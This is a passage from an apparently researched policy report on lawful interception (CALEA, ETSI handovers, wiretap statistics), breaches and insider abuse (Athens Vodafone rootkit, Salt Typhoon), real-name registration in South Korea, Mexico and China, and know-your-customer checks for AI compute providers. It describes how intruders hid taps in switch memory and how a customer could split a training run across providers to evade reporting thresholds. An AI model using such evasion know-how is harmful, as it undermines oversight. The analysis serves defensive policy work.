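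The protection for written messages is weaker. If agents break the statute's rules, a defendant can ask the court to exclude intercepted phone calls, but the statute gives no such remedy for texts and emails, so the defendant would have to show that the agents violated the Constitution. The rules are looser still for lists of the numbers a phone has called or received calls from, which police collect with pen registers and trap and trace devices. For these, a prosecutor only has to certify that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation, and the judge is then required to approve the request.

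### From the order to the agency

Under CALEA's *Assistance capability requirements*, part of the U.S. Code, a carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications from everyone else's, find the associated call records, and deliver both to a place the intercepting agency chooses. It must do this without the subscriber noticing and must protect information about the interception.

The law doesn't allow agencies to dictate the design. Industry standards do most of that work, and a carrier that follows a published standard counts as complying. In Europe the duty to intercept comes from national laws, while ETSI, a European standards body, specifies how operators hand over the results. ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Handover interface for the lawful interception of telecommunications traffic* (2018) divides the connection between operator and agency into three ports. 3GPP, the organization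 that writes the standards for mobile networks, uses the same division:

- HI1 carries administrative information, such as the request to start or stop an interception.
- HI2 carries information about each communication, such as the numbers involved and the time.
- HI3 carries the content.

In the fentanyl case, the agency would send the order to the carrier, where an employee would check it and enter the number in an administration system. Under a provision printed beside the U.S. Code's *Notices of capacity requirements*, an interception in a carrier's switching premises may start only with lawful authorization and a deliberate act by an individual employee.

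The administration system then passes the number to the switches, the computers that connect calls. When the suspect phones a supplier, the switch connects the call as usual and copies the speech. A separate system, called a mediation function, converts the data to the agreed format and delivers it to the agency. The call record goes through HI2 and the speech through HI3, with a reference number that lets the agency match them. An agency with permission only for call records gets nothing through HI3, so the network's design follows the legal distinction between records and content.

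| Step | Who can see targets | Which targets they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | The judge and the investigators | Those in one case, and earlier applications about the same people |
| Administration system | Authorized employees of the carrier | All targets on that carrier's network |
| Copying in the switch | Anyone with deep enough access to the switch | Those active on that switch |
| Mediation and delivery | The staff who run the carrier's interception equipment | Those whose data passes through it |
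| Monitoring center | The agency | Its own |

When two agencies tap the same phone, 3GPP standards require the network to keep the two interceptions strictly separate. When two targets call each other, the network handles the interception of each one separately. No agency therefore needs to see another's targets. However, the carrier holds the full list of people under surveillance on its network, which makes it the kind of concentrated target for attackers that critics of key escrow warned about.

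A carrier can listen to ordinary calls without escrowed keys. Mobile networks encrypt the radio link between a phone and the nearest base station, but the call then crosses the carrier's core network without that protection. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act doesn't require a carrier to decrypt customers' communications unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the key. It also exempts "information services". The Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband providers and many internet telephone services in 2005, but chatbots probably remain exempt, so police who want conversation logs must demand them from the AI company under other laws.

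### Orders, arrests and convictions

American courts must publish a count of criminal wiretaps every year. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorized wiretaps, 873 by federal judges and 862 by state judges. The total fell 24% from 2024, largely because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog that year, and was 58% lower than in 2015. By comparison, banks and other businesses file millions of reports of suspicious activity a year.

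Judges granted 1,242 wiretap extensions in 2025. The average wiretap ran for 47 days, and the longest ran for 330. Just over half of the applications cited drugs as the most serious offense. The average cost was $92,963 among the 804 wiretaps for which officials reported a cost.

Judges almost never refuse wiretap applications. In 2005, courts denied one application, while police completed 1,773 wiretaps. The law requires the Wiretap Report to count refusals, but the text of the 2025 edition doesn't mention any. The low number could mean that judges approve whatever they receive, or that prosecutors, who first need approval from their own superiors, don't submit weak applications. A count of refusals can't distinguish between these explanations, and it leaves out applications that a judge sent back for more evidence or narrowed before signing.

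By the end of 2025, police had arrested 5,633 people as a result of that year's wiretaps. Courts had convicted 503 of them, a number that will grow as more cases conclude. Courts also convicted 1,217 people in 2025 as a result of wiretaps from earlier years. These figures link surveillance to results much more closely than anything shown for bank reports. The average of about three arrests per wiretap is misleading, though, because one judicial circuit in Florida reported 869 of the arrests. The figures also do not show how many of these people police would have caught by other means, although the necessity requirement is supposed to exclude cases that ordinary methods could solve.

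In the 1990s the FBI warned that encryption would block wiretaps. The warning was premature, since encryption had not stopped a single wiretap in the figures that Blaze cited in 2011. The problem is now real, as investigators encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not decrypt 486 of them, or 28% of all authorized wiretaps.

Prosecutors supplied no data for the report on 329 of the authorized wiretaps, in some cases to protect ongoing investigations. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also leaves out interceptions under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers spying and terrorism, so the public gets its best figures on drug cases and much less information on national security.

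### The Athens wiretaps

Someone used the interception functions of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, without any order. The targets were about 100 Vodafone customers, including the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military staff, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. The fullest technical account is *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, which draws on depositions to a Greek parliamentary inquiry.

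The intruders installed their software in three of Vodafone's switches between 4 and 10 August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened. When a tapped phone made or received a call, the switch sent a copy to one of 14 "shadow" phones, where someone could listen to the call or record it. Text messages sent to the shadow phones gave the target's location. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls the intruders heard.

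Vodafone didn't notice the illegal taps because its network had only half of an interception system. In a complete one, the management system lists the taps that staff have requested, each of which should have a court order, and the switch lists the taps actually running. An auditor can compare the two lists, and any tap that appears only on the switch's list is probably illegal.

Vodafone had not bought the system for managing taps. In January 2003, Ericsson, the Swedish maker of the switches, delivered a software upgrade that included the tapping component. The network could now copy calls, but it had no list of approved taps and no screen where operators might notice an unapproved one. The intruders started their taps directly in the switch, which left none of the usual records.

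The missing management system was only part of the explanation, because the intruders also hid their activity in the switch. Their software kept the tapped numbers in its own area of memory instead of the switch's official list, and it altered the tools that technicians would have used to find it. Even with the management system installed, its list of taps might have matched the switch's while the illegal taps continued. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend sending logs to a separate computer with its own software, where an intruder in the switch can't change them.

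The intruders exposed the operation by mistake when they updated their software on 24 January 2005 and the new version stopped some text messages from being delivered. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers examined stored copies of the switch's memory and found the list of tapped numbers, then the software, which was equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code. They told Vodafone on 4 March.

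Vodafone then made it much harder to find the culprits. Its chief executive ordered the software removed on 8 March, which almost certainly warned the intruders. If it had kept running, the police might have located the shadow phones. The switches had kept their logs for only five days, to leave room for billing data. In July an upgrade wiped the access records on two servers, and Vodafone later destroyed the visitors' books for the relevant period on its normal schedule. The company had reported the affair to the prime minister's office instead of the police or the independent privacy regulator.

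On 9 March Costas Tsalikidis, who was in charge of network planning at Vodafone Greece, died in an apparent suicide. Investigators never established that he was involved in the taps, and his family's lawyer disputed that he had killed himself. Suspicion also fell on American intelligence agencies and on employees of a Greek contractor that wrote software for Ericsson. In 2015 The Intercept reported that Greek authorities had issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer.

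The government made the case public in February 2006, and the privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million that December. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis noted that Blaze saw the affair as evidence that interception features attract abuse. The timing supports Blaze's view. The tapping function had been in the network for about two years when the Greek decree on lawful interception procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, the day the prime minister learned that his phone was tapped.

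### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, did damage on a larger scale. It broke into at least nine American telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, according to Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). The intrusions became public in the autumn of 2024.

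In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that the attackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the attackers had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from American police. The New York Times reported that the attackers had a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that the Justice Department was monitoring. China could use such a list to work out which of its agents the United States had noticed and which it had not.

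The attackers relied on publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). A carrier with unpatched equipment would have been vulnerable even without a wiretap system. CALEA did, however, ensure that every carrier had a list of police targets for an intruder to find.

The FCC responded on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. CALEA requires carriers to ensure that interceptions on their switching premises start "only" with lawful authorization. The FCC ruled that this requires carriers to prevent all unauthorized interception, by hackers as well as police. It added that carriers would be unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, using multifactor authentication and patching known flaws. It also proposed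 rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies to write, update and carry out plans for managing cybersecurity risk.

The trade associations for wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and in November 2025, under new leadership, it did so by two votes to one. The majority argued that the duty covers only a carrier's switching premises, not its whole network. It also argued that "interception" in American law means capturing communications in transit, whereas many of the precautions protect stored data. Finally, it said the FCC couldn't enforce its reading of CALEA without first making rules. The associations welcomed the decision, saying it preserved their ability to respond quickly (USTelecom, *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA*, 2025).

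The legal argument is reasonable, since the law mentions only switching premises. The claim that voluntary cooperation works better is weaker, because the FCC relied mostly on the associations' own account of what carriers had done. One senator complained that she had asked the carriers for proof that the intruders were gone and received none. Commissioner Gomez dissented, arguing that companies have few incentives to fix the weaknesses that made the attack possible (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025).

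In 2026, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg investigation of a report that CISA had commissioned in 2022, which warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA withheld the report for four years, then released a redacted copy after EPIC sued. It concentrated on SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to communicate with each other. Former officials told Bloomberg that the Salt Typhoon attackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in, which casts doubt on Senator Ron Wyden's claim that publishing the report would have prevented the attack. In August, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that House investigators had found three Chinese state-owned carriers still keeping equipment or network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared on routes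 to Salt Typhoon's servers.

Intruders have also breached the law enforcement side of the system. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network that holds the results of pen registers and trap and trace orders, according to the Associated Press. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) said the bureau uses the network to manage wiretaps and that it contains personal information about the subjects of investigations. A commentator quoted by CPO Magazine attributed the breach to suspected Chinese state hackers, but the FBI did not name a culprit in its notice to Congress.

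Congress has not required carriers to secure their networks. In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would create voluntary security practices and a voluntary certification for carriers, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

### Abuse by authorized users

Police officers and prosecutors have also misused their access. After the September 11 attacks, an FBI unit began sending telephone companies "exigent letters", in which it cited an emergency to request call records immediately and often promised that a subpoena would follow. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the unit had sent more than 700 of these letters between 2003 and 2005, covering about 3,000 telephone numbers. In many cases there was no emergency, and nobody had requested a subpoena.

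The companies could have refused, but three of them had employees working in the FBI unit's offices. A second report in 2010 found that agents sometimes asked these employees for records by email, by telephone or on a sticky note. The employees also gave agents "sneak peeks", telling them whether a number's records contained anything interesting before any legal request. CALEA's requirement that a carrier employee act deliberately is a useful check only if that employee is willing to refuse an agent they work with.

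Exigent letters produced call records, which the law protects less than conversations. Tara Lenich, a prosecutor in Brooklyn, intercepted conversations by forging judges' signatures on wiretap orders. For more than a year, starting in 2015, she listened to the phones of a police detective and a fellow prosecutor for personal reasons. She pleaded guilty and received a year in prison. A judge should have read an application before signing each order, but the carriers saw only the orders and complied because they looked genuine. A digital signature from the court, which the carriers' systems could check automatically, would have stopped her.

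The annual wiretap report revealed none of these cases. An inspector general's audit ordered by Congress uncovered the FBI case, and colleagues of Lenich discovered her scheme. A forged order never reaches a court, so no judge could have counted it for the report.

### Why the system lasted

CALEA has survived these failures partly because customers can't avoid it by switching telephone companies. Every carrier has the same duty, so none can advertise a line that police can't tap. Congress also authorized $500 million to help carriers adapt older equipment, and agencies must pay carriers' reasonable expenses for each wiretap. Clipper, by contrast, depended on customers buying a worse product with their own money.

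The law's limits also helped. Officials can defend a wiretap as a judge's decision about a particular suspect, but they can't defend millions of bank reports that way. The published number of criminal wiretaps is small and has fallen. Because the law did not restrict customers' own encryption, it avoided the fight that ended Clipper. This compromise hinders the police more now than it did in 1994, since a criminal can install an encrypted messaging app in a minute.

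It is much harder to tell whether the public trusts the system. People can't see it working, and most will never receive a notice, so their silence is poor evidence of consent. Clipper buyers at least knew the chip was in the telephone. In December 2024, while carriers were still trying to remove Salt Typhoon from their networks, CISA and FBI officials advised Americans to use encrypted messages and calls, which can't be deciphered through a wiretap at the carrier.

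## Real-name registration of every user

In many countries, a telephone company must identify every customer before it connects a line, although it copies calls only for the customers an agency names. Some governments have extended the identification requirement to people who comment on websites, and China applies it to AI services. These schemes identify everyone in advance, regardless of risk, so that the authorities can find the name of someone who later breaks the law. South Korea had such a scheme for its largest websites from 2007 to 2012, and its case is the best documented.

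### South Korea's rule for commenters

South Korea's real-name rules began with a 2004 amendment to its election law, which required people to prove their identity before posting on election-related sites. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* attributes the amendment to incumbent politicians' worries about how unregulated comments would affect their election results. Around 2005, anonymous users exposed and attacked several private individuals online, and in January 2007 parliament passed a broader rule.

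The rule took effect on 27 July 2007 and covered 35 private operators as well as public bodies. *제한적본인확인제본격시행* (2007), a Korean article on the launch, lists 16 portals and five sites for user-made content, each with at least 300,000 visitors a day, and 14 news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of covered sites rose from 37 to 153. It peaked at 167 in 2010 and fell to 146 in 2011, partly because some sites had switched to comment tools run by social networks, which the rule did not cover.

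The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2012), the ruling that ended the law, contains the fullest description of the checks. A site could verify people by fax, in person or through a government-approved digital certificate, but these methods were too awkward for most, so sites usually relied on credit rating agencies. The agencies checked a person's name against a resident registration number (the national identity number), a mobile number or a credit card. The user could then post under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity information until six months after the post came down. If a site ignored an order to comply, the regulator could fine it up to 30 million won, or about $30,000.

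A matching name and number showed that such a person existed, but not that this person was at the keyboard.

### Did abuse fall?

The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and that the share fell by only 0.9 percentage points in 2008, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). This comparison may miss part of the rule's effect. The government studied the effects in September 2007, according to the information-security magazine 정보보호뉴스's *2008년 제한적본인확인제적용대상사업자선정* (2008). If the 13.9% came from that study, it was measured two months after the rule took effect, after any immediate drop.

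Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, used a better design. They collected posts from two political discussion forums, one belonging to a portal where people wrote under nicknames and the other to a newspaper that already displayed real names. They searched the posts for 34 swear words, compared the 60 days before the law with the 60 days after, and used the same period in 2006 as a control.

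| Share of posts with a listed swear word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by about 1.5 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.7 points a year earlier. The fall was substantial, since only about one post in twenty there contained a swear word. It is less clear that individuals became more polite. Among 199 users who had sworn on that forum in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after it, compared with 30% of the comparison group in 2006. The decline may therefore be due more to changes in who was posting, and how much, than to users who stopped swearing. Cho and Kim also followed the forums for six months after the law, but this period included a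 presidential election, which brought in many more posts.

Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, examined another Korean community portal. Abuse fell only in replies to posts that were already abusive, not in the posts themselves. People wrote less and deleted more of what they had written. According to Cho and Kim, the study covered only ten days on each side of the law, so it can't show whether people came back. On the nickname forum that Cho and Kim studied, the number of posts fell at first, but they found no lasting drop in participation.

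The law may also have changed less than its wording suggests. Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, and that existing members did not have to do anything more. For these members, the main change may have been learning that the authorities could find them.

### The Nate and Cyworld breach

In July 2011 SK Communications, which ran the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld, announced that intruders had probably taken the personal information of nearly all its 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people. The intruders took names, usernames, email addresses and phone numbers, according to Yoon (2011), in *Personal info of 35 mil. Nate, Cyworld users feared leaked*. They also took passwords and resident registration numbers, which the company said it had encrypted. The regulator was most worried about telephone fraud, in which callers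 use a victim's own details to pose as the police or a bank.

According to the Supreme Court of Korea (2018), the intruder recorded a database administrator's keystrokes to get his password, entered the system through employees' computers, and copied the records into a compressed file of about 10 gigabytes. He then sent the data out with an ordinary file-transfer program. One employee had gone home without logging out of his computer. The court held that a company should ensure staff log out even though the official security standard did not mention it. But it dismissed the users' appeal for damages, since the intruder already had the password and could have got in anyway.

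The real-name law was only partly to blame for this file. It covered Nate, but the regulator treated social networks as private spaces outside the rule, and many Korean companies collected resident numbers whether or not they had to. Intruders had already stolen data on more than 10 million people from the shopping site Auction in 2008. The law added a duty to collect and keep identities, so a cautious site could not reduce its risk by holding less data. In December 2011 the regulator said it would review the system, according to The Korea Times (2011).

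### Why the Constitutional Court struck the law down

Media Today, an online news company, challenged the law, along with three people who had tried to post anonymously on YouTube's Korean site and two news sites. The Constitutional Court ruled for them unanimously on 23 August 2012. It accepted that preventing defamation and helping victims were legitimate aims. It also rejected the argument that the checks amounted to censorship, because they did not depend on a post's content.

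The court mainly objected that the state could achieve the same aims less intrusively. Police could trace an offender through an IP address, sites could take down unlawful posts, and victims could sue. An offender might avoid the trace by using someone else's computer, but the real-name check could be evaded just as easily with someone else's name and number. The law also treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". Since many posts stay online permanently, a site might have to keep the posters' identities indefinitely.

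The court then weighed the law's public benefit against its harms. It found no evidence, even in research submitted by the regulator, that defamatory posts had fallen significantly. It also found that people unsure of what the law prohibited would probably keep quiet, and that foreigners without a resident number could not post at all.

Korean users could also move to foreign sites, which gained an advantage over local companies. In 2009 Google refused to verify YouTube's Korean users and switched off uploads and comments for them. Users could post again just by changing their country setting, according to Global Voices, and the regulator decided that the law did not apply to YouTube.

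The weakness in the court's answer on tracing is that an IP address leads to a person only if an internet or telephone company knows its subscriber, so the judges were relying on those companies' identity checks. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Identity Verification of Potential Subscribers to Mobile Communications Services* (2019) upheld the duty of phone companies to verify every new subscriber. In 2021 the court struck down the checks on news sites during election campaigns, but a year later it upheld checks on public bodies' message boards by five votes to four, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

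In a 2019 South Korean poll, taken after a celebrity's death that many people blamed on malicious comments, 69.5% supported requiring real names for online comments again and 24% opposed it. Son and Jeong (2019) debated the result in *인터넷 실명제*. Jeong, a law professor, argued that requiring real names discourages abuse in advance and is gentler than prosecuting people afterwards. Son, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Open Net, replied that only about a tenth of people write comments on news sites, and few of those are abusive, so the rule would put everyone under suspicion because of a small minority.

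### Registering SIM cards

Compulsory SIM registration ties each mobile number to an identified person. By 2021, more than 150 countries required it, according to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Governments usually justify it as a way to fight kidnapping, extortion and terrorism.

Mexico has tried three times to register mobile phone users by name. Its first register, Renaut, opened in 2009. Customers could register by text message, and many numbers were registered in the name of the president, Felipe Calderón. Newspapers soon reported that copies of the data were on sale, and Congress abolished the register in 2011. A 2021 law would have created a new one with biometric data such as fingerprints, but the Supreme Court struck it down in April 2022 as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. Rules that took effect in January 2026 drop both the biometrics and the central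 register. Operators instead check each customer's identity document and keep the records themselves. As first published, the rules gave existing customers until the end of June 2026 to register or lose service.

The evidence that registration reduces crime is poor. The GSMA has reported finding no empirical study that shows such an effect. Its members pay for the checks, so it has a reason to be sceptical, but supporters have not produced a convincing study either. The effect is hard to measure because governments often introduce registration alongside other measures, when crime is already rising.

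In South Korea, some people get around the check by using phone service registered in someone else's name. Prosecutors charged a man who had sent copies of his identity document and bankbook through a messaging app, according to Asia Economy. Anyone who lets others use phone service in their name faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. The trial court doubted that this law was constitutional, partly because it could also criminalize parents who open a line for a child.

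Asia Economy reported that the authorities could ask an operator for a subscriber's name, resident number and address without a warrant, and that subscribers would not find out unless they checked. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, cites reports that agencies obtained identifying information on 5.84 million phone numbers and other accounts in 2011 alone. That is more than one for every ten residents, although one person can have several accounts. It is also thousands of times the number of criminal wiretaps in the United States in a year. Wiretaps are a very different power because they capture conversations, but the comparison shows how easily the authorities can identify people once a register exists and no judge has to approve.

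### China's rule for AI services

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies that provide phone lines, internet access, messaging or online publishing to obtain users' real identities, and to refuse service to anyone who will not provide them. In January 2023 the government extended this requirement to what it calls deep synthesis, meaning technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. Article 9 of those rules requires providers to verify users through a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the national online identity service. Providers may not let unverified users publish information.

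A draft of China's separate rules for generative AI, issued in April 2023, would have required every user to provide their real identity. The final version, in force since that August, left out that requirement. The deep synthesis rules still apply to most of the same products, but their explicit ban on serving unverified users concerns publishing, so it is less clear that a company must turn away an unverified person who only wants to ask a chatbot a private question.

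Apps generally meet the requirement by texting a code to the user's mobile number. Chinese operators register every SIM card against an identity document, and since December 2019 they have also scanned the buyer's face. The AI company therefore needs only the number, which the operator can link to a person, and doesn't have to collect identity documents. But the link depends on accurate SIM registration, and anyone holding a phone registered to someone else will pass the check.

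Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the rule's effect on AI misuse. The nearest evidence, on the 2017 law's effect on other websites, is mixed. Li and Hui analyzed more than 1.9 million posts on three large Chinese forums and found that real-name checks reduced piracy only very briefly, and that piracy increased in the long run. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two investment platforms that introduced the checks at different times. The information users posted became more reliable on the platform that introduced them first.

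### Casual and determined offenders

Universal binding creates the largest possible store of identity data, since it includes the many people who will never give cause for an opening. It is also least effective against the people it is most meant to catch, because someone planning a fraud can borrow, buy or steal a registration, just as the launderer at TD Bank used accounts in other people's names. The opening then leads to the registered person, who may be a victim or may have sold a SIM card for a little cash. Investigators can still learn something from that person, but the opening doesn't give them the offender's name.

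The best evidence against this pessimism is the fall in swearing on Cho and Kim's nickname forum and the improvement on the Chinese investment platform. Both concern behavior that ordinary people fall into and can easily stop. A commenter who is angry for ten minutes is unlikely to look for a stolen identity number. Registration may well help against harms of this kind, a benefit that a study of determined criminals would miss.

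A service may be able to discourage abuse with less data than real-name registration requires. In 2020 Naver, South Korea's largest portal, began showing each commenter's past comments to other readers, let people block individual commenters and improved its automatic filter. Comments that broke its rules fell by 63%, according to Asia Economy's *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%*. Naver credited the public histories with discouraging abuse and said the other two measures mainly hid it. A public history tied to a nickname holds people accountable for their comments without telling readers who they are. However, the figures are Naver's own, and it had also introduced identity verification, so we can't tell from them how well the histories would have worked alone.

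## Identity checks on people who rent computing power

China requires AI services to identify people who use a finished model. American proposals have focused on a much smaller group, the customers who rent enough computing power to train one. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. Most developers rent them from a cloud provider, because running their own data centers would be impractical. The few companies that rent out chips on that scale know how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time, whereas a government can't cut off access to a chip it has allowed to be exported.

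In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American providers did not have to verify their customers' identities. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed adapting banks' identity checks for these providers.

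### Egan and Heim's scheme

The checks would apply only above a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations a customer's chips perform. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models had needed that many. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so a customer at this level could afford the cost of complying. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, and rising budgets bring more developers above any fixed threshold.

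A customer approaching the threshold would give the provider its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of directors. It would also name its key staff and beneficial owners, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identification numbers. The provider would check these details against official registries and ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. The provider would keep a record of every large order it accepted or refused.

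The provider would therefore always know who the customer is, and the trigger would decide only what the government learns. The provider would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Such a profile might include a place on a sanctions list, unclear funding, internet addresses in a country of concern or a request for far more computing power than the best current models need. Egan and Heim do not propose that a judge approve the report or that the provider tell the customer about it, so in these ways it resembles a bank's suspicion report. A written profile leaves less to the judgment of the provider's staff, but it could still flag honest companies. A startup might match, whatever it planned to train, because one of its directors holds a post at a Chinese research institute.

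Egan and Heim also based their enforcement proposals on the history of bank regulation. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. They therefore wanted substantial fines for deliberate violations and suggested rewards for employees who report them.

### What a provider can see

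A provider can estimate how much computing power a customer uses without reading the customer's data. It knows the type of chip, the number of hours and how the chips are connected, because it needs these facts to fill the order and bill the customer. The estimate would also work with "confidential computing", a service some providers offer that makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

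Multiplying rental hours by a chip's top speed gives only a rough estimate of the work done. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and a training run might achieve 4×10¹⁴. The provider would then overestimate the work by a factor of 2.5. Customers also rent chips for experiments and failed attempts, and Egan and Heim note that the total could be two to four times what the final training run needs. A regulator would have to specify whether to count peak or actual operations, and whether to include experiments and failed attempts.

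Providers have a harder time seeing what the chips are doing. Training a model and running a finished one for many users both take a lot of computing power, and a provider can't easily verify what a customer says about its plans. The size of the cluster and the way its chips are connected offer some clues. Egan and Heim left other clues, such as patterns in network traffic, to future research.

### Splitting a run between providers

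Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a figure the Biden administration used in its AI rules. A customer who rents 10,000 chips, each performing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, gets 4×10¹⁸ operations a second in total and would reach the threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁸) = 2.5×10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

Egan and Heim suggested that providers set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If one provider supplied all the chips, these warnings would come after about 145 and 231 days. An order for 10,000 chips would probably attract attention much earlier, since customers usually negotiate orders of that size with a sales team. But if the customer rents 2,500 chips from each of four providers, each provider hosts 2.5×10²⁵ operations, too few to trigger either warning.

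| Providers sharing the run equally | Useful operations at each | Share of threshold | Share if the provider counts top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 100% | 250% |
| 2 | 5×10²⁵ | 50% | 125% |
| 4 | 2.5×10²⁵ | 25% | 62.5% |

Counting top speed would catch the two-way split and trigger the first warning in the four-way split. It would also catch customers who had done well under half of the work the threshold was meant to capture.

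Customers could try to avoid notice by splitting a training run among several providers, much as people structure cash deposits to avoid bank reports, but splitting a training run is much harder. Chips that train one model must exchange results constantly, so developers want them in a single cluster with very fast connections, and the links between rival providers are slower. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers, but it owned them all and the network between them. Other work, such as running experiments or generating training data, is easier to divide.

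Providers could detect an order split among them by comparing their customer lists. Competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other, and customers would not want their orders circulated. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. If each of the four providers listed every customer above a fifth of the threshold, they would find the customer that split its order, provided it had used the same name each time. If it had used four shell companies, the providers would have to compare the companies' owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners would help, but FinCEN has since exempted American companies from it.

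### The January 2024 proposal

The US government's plan grew out of two presidential orders. The first, signed by Donald Trump on 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added record-keeping on foreign customers who train large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, combined the two orders' requirements in a proposed rule, summarized in its *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024).

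Suppose a company in Brazil rents servers from a local reseller of an American cloud provider. The proposal would have worked like this:

1. The reseller runs a written customer identification program. It records the company's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verifies who the customer is.
2. The American provider makes sure that its reseller has such a program, and stops working with the reseller if it does not.
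3. If the company's order could result in the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks, the reseller tells the provider, which reports it to Commerce.
4. Commerce can impose "special measures", which restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreigners or from particular countries.

A provider with a good enough program for detecting and deterring abuse could ask for an exemption from the identification rules.

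The identity checks had no minimum size, so they would have covered a foreigner renting one small server. This was far broader than Egan and Heim wanted, although they had suggested combining light checks on everyone with full checks above the threshold. The definition of a large model, however, was narrow. Until Commerce wrote its own, Biden's order counted a model only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and the cluster that trained it had a top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A model trained on the 10,000 H100s in the example would exceed 10²⁶ operations after 289 days, but it would not count because the cluster's top speed is only about 10¹⁹ operations a second.

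Trade groups for hosting companies objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim had seen the same risk in any scheme that the United States ran alone. Privacy advocates objected to the end of anonymous hosting, which dissidents and journalists use as well as criminals. Providers also can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. These objections are strong against checks on small accounts but much weaker against checks on training runs, since a customer who spends tens of millions of dollars on chips has already had to satisfy the provider that it can pay.

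Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left Trump's own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still have required the identity checks, though it does not appear to have done so. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said companies needed the legal clarity.

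### Chinese customers and the gap in the law

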